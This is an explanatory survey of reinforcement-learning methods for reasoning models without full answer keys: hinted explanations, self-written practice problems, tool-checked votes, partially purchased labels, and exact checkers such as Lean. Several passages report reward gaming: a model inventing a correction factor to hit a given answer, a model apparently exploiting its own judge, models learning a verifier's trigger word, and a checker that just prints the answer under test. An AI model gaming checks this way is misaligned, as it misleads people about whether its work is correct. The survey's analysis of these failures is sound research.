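*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only the final answer. The model receives a problem and its correct answer, then writes an explanation of how to reach that answer. Alongside the usual GRPO update, training makes the model more likely to give this explanation when it sees only the problem. Since the explanation is in the model's own style, it should be easier to learn than an expert's.

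Zhou and colleagues prove that explanations written this way are, on average, at least as likely to lead to the correct answer as the model's ordinary reasoning. Let X be the chance that a given chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer. If the model picks explanations according to Bayes' rule, it picks each chain with a probability proportional to its usual probability times X. The average of X then changes from E[X] to

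E[X²] / E[X],

which is never smaller. Suppose the model reasons soundly 10% of the time and then gets the right answer in 90% of cases, while its faulty reasoning gets it in 1%. Its ordinary reasoning leads to the right answer about 10% of the time, and its explanations would do so 82% of the time.

A real model may not follow Bayes' rule when someone tells it the answer. In the carbon dioxide problem, the answer 3.71 might lead it to try a logarithm. But it might also keep the linear formula, get 5.35, and invent a correction factor to turn that into 3.71.

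In an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model trained with explanations solved 23% of the hardest level of MATH problems within four samples. It solved 12% when expert solutions replaced the explanations, and 2% with GRPO alone. The base model solved 9% within 128 samples. These baselines look too low. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the base model solved about 50% of the test problems within 64 samples, whereas Mirzaei's Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 55.7% of MATH-500 with one sample. The prompt, length limit or answer format may have lowered the base model's scores, in which case part of the gain came from fixing that.

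Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning will probably help little if the model can't produce better reasoning even when it knows the answer.

### Practice problems that the model writes itself

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, present the strongest challenge to the idea that hints must come from outside. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes practice problems with answers, without seeing the hard problems used to measure the student's improvement. The student trains for ten steps on a set of 64 practice problems and is rewarded for matching the teacher's answers. It then attempts some of the hard problems, and the teacher is rewarded according to how much the student has improved on them. Several copies of the student train on each set. When the average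 improvement is large enough, the researchers keep the set that helped most. Of the copies trained on that set, the one with the median improvement becomes the student's new starting point.

True answers enter this loop at three points:

- They identify the hard problems, which are those with no correct answer in 128 samples.
- They determine the teacher's reward, because measuring the student's improvement means checking its answers to hard problems.
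- They supply rewards in the final stage, when a fresh student trains on both the kept practice problems and the hard training problems.

Nobody checks the teacher's answers during training. After training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of the kept problems to be well posed and only 32.8% to have a fully correct solution.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the students on 360 hard MATH problems that neither copy had trained on.

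| Training | Solved within 32 samples |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.5% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems, plus practice problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% |
| SOAR's practice problems only | 18.1% |
| Hard problems, plus SOAR's practice problems | 18.9% |
| Hard problems, plus 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% |

The student that trained only on practice problems did almost as well as the one that also trained on hard problems, so the model supplied nearly all the useful training material itself, and true answers were used mainly to select it. Even an untrained teacher's problems sometimes helped the student, though less reliably. The teacher in the third row got a higher reward for harder problems, as long as the student could sometimes solve them. This reward used no true answers, and one of the three teachers trained with it wrote problems that taught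 the student almost nothing.

| Method | Text from outside the model | Use of true answers |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | opening of a reference solution | rewarding final answers |
| Copying | whole solution | usually checking the solution before training |
| ExPO | none except the answer | prompting explanations and rewarding final answers |
| SOAR | none | choosing hard problems, rewarding the teacher and final training |

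SOAR's hard problems may not have been far beyond the base model's reach, since it solved 7.5% of the test problems within 32 new samples. The filter also allowed only 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some attempts may have failed because they were cut off before reaching the answer. The method also requires a lot of computation. Each run with a 3-billion-parameter model took at least two days on 32 graphics processors. A modified version in *CompassPlay* (2026) used 109 processor-hours, but it ran for 20 rounds, a tenth of SOAR's maximum number of rounds.

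Other tests of intermediate problems have had mixed results. In programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found only modest gains, which depended on the order of the training problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its self-play method solved nearly 10% of 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. That comparison favours self-play because it leaves out any problems that only the ordinary method solved.

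*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) goes further and trains a model only on its own reviews of failed attempts. On two software tasks that the model had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, its success rates rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. But a model that already had those success rates before training would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

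### Errors in the hint

Reference solutions can be wrong. One of the hard problems in POPE is to find the smallest n for which there is a set of n different numbers, each the sum of k others in the set. For k = 2, the six numbers ±1, ±2 and ±3 work. The reference solution gives the answer k + 4 and describes a set that is meant to have that size. But the set has k + 1 numbers plus another four, which makes k + 5, so a model that continues from this opening starts with a miscount. The solution also doesn't list the numbers.

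Checking the final answer limits the harm from bad hints, because an attempt that ends in a wrong answer earns no reward. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds another safeguard by keeping a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem. Some bad hints may be useful. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, hints from weaker models were sometimes misleading and lowered the average reward during training, but the trained model had higher coverage than one trained without them.

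These safeguards fail if the answer key contains the same mistake as the hint. If someone used the linear formula to write both the solution and the key for a doubling of carbon dioxide, training would reward 5.35 and reject the correct answer, 3.71.

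## Checks by programs, proof checkers and a few true labels

A developer without a reliable answer key can have a program recompute each answer, pay for correct answers to a small share of the questions, or choose problems whose answers can be checked exactly, such as sums or formal proofs. These checks catch different errors, but all of them work less well when every sample gives the same wrong answer to a question.

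### Votes weighted by a program

TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority answers, can reward a common mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes T³RL, a version that checks each sample before counting the votes. A second language model reads the sample and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer from the problem statement. If the program's result matches the sample's answer, the sample counts as several votes, five in the best setting. Otherwise it counts as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

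Suppose ten samples of the car question give 45 six times, the correct 40 three times and 42 once. If the only samples that pass are two of those with 40, 40 wins by 11 votes to 6. But if two of the samples with 45 also pass, 45 wins by 14 to 11. That could happen if the checking model also averages the two speeds. Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes, but a model still chooses what to calculate, and Python will compute (30 + 60)/2 whether or not averaging is the right method.

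The table shows the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 after each kind of training, in percent.

| Difficulty level | Plain majority votes | Votes weighted by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 47.0 | 49.0 |

The paper emphasises that the relative gain grows with difficulty, reaching 4.3% at level 5. In absolute terms, the gain stays at about two percentage points from level 3 upwards. Over the whole benchmark it is 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The evidence is better on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The weighted vote also did better in all 15 combinations of five models (1 to 4 billion parameters) and three benchmarks.

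The check changed the winning answer in 5.4% of cases on AIME 2024, 10.8% on AMC and 12.9% on MATH-500. These rates include changes from right to wrong and from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure how often the check corrected a wrong majority. In a comparison without any training, with 16 samples per question, weighting the votes raised accuracy from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME, from 49.4% to 51.5% on AMC and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. The check therefore corrected a net of at most about two wrong majorities per hundred questions.

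The effect is small partly because the check is unreliable. A checking model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the right verdict about 73% of the time, and fewer than four in ten of the samples it passed were correct. Such a check can still help if correct samples pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of the correct samples pass and a fifth of the wrong ones do. A correct sample then counts for 3 votes on average and a wrong one for 1.8, so the correct answer can win with just over 60% as many samples as its rival. In the car question, the correct answer has only half as many samples as its rival, so it would usually still lose.

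Part of the gain came from the second opinion rather than the code. When the checking model gave its verdict without running any code, accuracy on AIME rose to 18.3%, an increase about half as large as the full gain.

The check helped much more on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The checking model translated each puzzle into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tested the proposed answer against them. Plain majority training lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checked votes raised it to 78.5%. With two characters, each puzzle had only four possible answers, so at least one sample was likely to be right.

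Even a perfect check of this kind can't correct a unanimous error. If all ten samples give 45 and the program prints 40, every sample fails the check but keeps its single vote, so 45 wins with all ten votes. The program's answer is right, but T³RL uses it only to check the samples and doesn't count it as a vote. All ten samples then get the same reward, so GRPO makes no update.

### True answers for a fifth of the questions

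CARE, the method in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), combines majority-vote labels with a limited number of true answers. The model answers each question eight times, and two small classifiers take its hidden states, the sample lengths and the vote split as input. The first classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be correct. The questions with the highest estimates, 10% or 25% of each batch depending on the model, keep their majority answer as the label. The second classifier ranks the remaining questions by how much a true answer would change the training update. CARE obtains true answers for the highest-ranked questions, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the rest.

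Wang and colleagues trained on 17,398 DAPO problems for two passes, so the budget allowed them to obtain about 7,000 answers. The classifiers learn from these same answers.

The ranking depends on a quantity called the *corrective advantage gap*. Every sample has one GRPO advantage if the majority answer serves as the label, Ãᵢ, and another if the true answer does, Aᵢ. The gap is

√(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²), summed over the eight samples.

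CARE has to estimate the gap, because computing it requires the true answer. For the car question, the exact values would be:

| Eight samples | Majority answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 eight times | right | 0 |
| 45 seven times, 40 once | wrong | 5.66 |
| 45 five times, 40 twice, 42 once | wrong | 5.28 |
| 45 five times, three other wrong answers | wrong | 2.83 |
| 45 eight times | wrong | 0 |

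The gap is largest when one sample is correct and the other seven give the same wrong answer, because the majority label would then penalise the only sample that should be rewarded. Without that correct sample, the gap is zero, as it is when the majority is correct. CARE's selection rule therefore can't find unanimous errors, because it puts them at the bottom of the list with the questions that the model always gets right. Getting true answers for randomly chosen questions would at least turn up unanimous errors as often as they occur.

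This is not a flaw for CARE's purpose, because even if it obtained the answer to such a question, all eight samples would score zero and the update would still be zero. The answer would be useful only to a method that shows it to the model, as ExPO does when it prompts the model to explain a known answer.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, for three Qwen3 base models.

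| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority answers, with true ones for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Majority answers, with true ones for the 20% with the largest gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random purchases brought almost no improvement, because the other 80% of questions kept their majority answers, including the wrong ones. In the fourth row, Wang and colleagues used the full answer key to pick the questions with the largest true gaps, which no real buyer could do, and this still did worse than CARE. The main difference is that CARE drops majority answers it rates as unreliable. Much of its advantage seems to come from this, since several of the simpler methods also improved when they trained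 only on the purchased answers.

In the training curves, most of the other methods collapsed, while CARE stayed stable over both passes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues lasted about four passes before collapsing. The benefit was larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to eight characters. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of them before training, 9.4% after training on majority answers, 91.0% after training with CARE and 92.7% after training on all the true answers.

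### Sums that a program can score exactly

For some problems, a program can score any attempt, so no one has to pay for correct answers. In the Countdown task, a model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 as 25 + 3 × 7. Finding the expression takes some search, but a program can check it with one calculation.

He and colleagues used Countdown in a final experiment on what they call external rewards. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these problems. However, the reward came from the model itself, which read its own expression and judged it right or wrong. An exact scoring program supplied the rewards only in a comparison run. The experiment therefore tests self-judging on a task where judging is easy.

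Self-judging worked much better here than rewarding the model for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts began to agree less often with the exact scores, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own judge. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, and the share of truly correct expressions rose throughout. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%. Self-judging also worked for this version with two wordings of the judging prompt, but for the base model with only one.

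He and colleagues argue that a program that checks arithmetic stays equally reliable however much the model changes. This is true, but the dip at step 200 shows that the reliability of a model's verdicts can change, even on simple sums.

Countdown is also small enough to solve without a language model. A program can try every way of combining four numbers with the four arithmetic operations and brackets, since there are at most 7,680. Exact checking is more interesting for problems with too many candidates to list.

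### Proof checkers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proof checkers are programs that test whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. In the language Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof as code, which the checker then tests. In October 2026, proof checking confirmed a result that few specialists would have predicted.

The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three true-or-false variables, for example that x is true, or y is false, or z is true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding faster algorithms. In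 Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, whose exponent grows in proportion to

n × log log n / √(log n).

This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any fixed positive c it is smaller than cn once n is large enough. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the other refutation, which also has a Lean proof.

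Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis, so a judge trained on their papers, or a vote among models trained on the same papers, might well have marked a refutation as a mistake. Lean checks only the steps of the proof, so even a belief that everyone shares does not affect the result.

But Lean can't check whether the statement is the one people meant. If someone translated the car question into Lean as the mean of 30 and 60, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 45. A person still has to read the statement. Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version correctly expresses the intended theorem, with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem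 is correct, but it doesn't provide a faster way to solve any real 3-SAT problem.

A formal proof may also fail to match the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. If the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, the theorem still holds, but nobody has checked the argument that people will read. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

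### Training, sampling and missing candidates

The refutations show that AI search can now reach major results that an exact checker can confirm, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to sample. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Those tokens could be one very long line of reasoning from a model that might succeed nearly every time, or 140 separate attempts of 100,000 tokens each from a model that might succeed less than once in a hundred attempts.

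OpenAI's model reached a similar result independently at about the same time, which makes a single lucky sample a less likely explanation. But we still can't tell how much was due to training and how much to sampling, because both could have contributed in both companies' models. Telling them apart would require giving the same problem and the same budget to a model before and after reinforcement learning, many times over, and comparing the success rates. Yue and colleagues made that comparison for much smaller models on competition problems. It would be hard to make fairly for 3-SAT now, since any model trained on recent text may have seen the answer.

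Exact checking also can't help when no correct candidate turns up. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. When an attempt fails, Lean usually reports which step is wrong, and a model can use that to repair a proof that is nearly right. If every attempt follows a hopeless approach, knowing which step failed doesn't show the model what to try instead.

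### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A test suite for a program is a weaker check than a formal proof, because it covers only some inputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that computes the average speed for a return trip, and every test uses the same speed in both directions. A program that takes the mean of the two speeds passes every test, even though it is wrong when the speeds differ. It is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that the check accepts. More tests with equal speeds would not expose the mistake, but a test with speeds of 30 and 60 would.

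If a model writes a correct program with probability p, and a wrong one that passes with probability f, the first program to pass is correct with probability

p / (p + f).

More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but they leave this ratio unchanged. They can even make the overall results worse, because the problems that still need more attempts tend to be those with a bad ratio. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of problem. On easy ones, p is 50% and f is 1%. On hard ones, p is 0.1% and f is 2%. A system that keeps sampling until a program passes, or until it runs out of attempts, would get these results:

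| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 1.5% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 10.1% | 40.5% |
| 100 | 51.1% | 42.9% | 6.0% |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts adds fewer than two correct programs per hundred problems and about 33 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, ten attempts are much better than a hundred. With a perfect test suite, f would be zero and extra attempts could only help.

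Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), using two sets of short programming problems with incomplete tests. They found that weaker models produced more false positives, so no number of attempts would let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts could be below ten. The models they tested are now old, but the limit comes from the incomplete tests and applies to any model that sometimes writes a wrong program that passes.

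During training, false positives also earn rewards, so a model can learn to produce them. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word taught models to write that word. A checking model can also cause false positives by copying the answer it is supposed to check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that a checking model with only 0.5 billion parameters often skipped the calculation and wrote a program that just printed the sample's own answer, so the sample passed whether it was right or wrong. One such program contained only comments and an instruction to print 1. With this checker, a model of the same size averaged 14.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.7% after training on plain majority votes.
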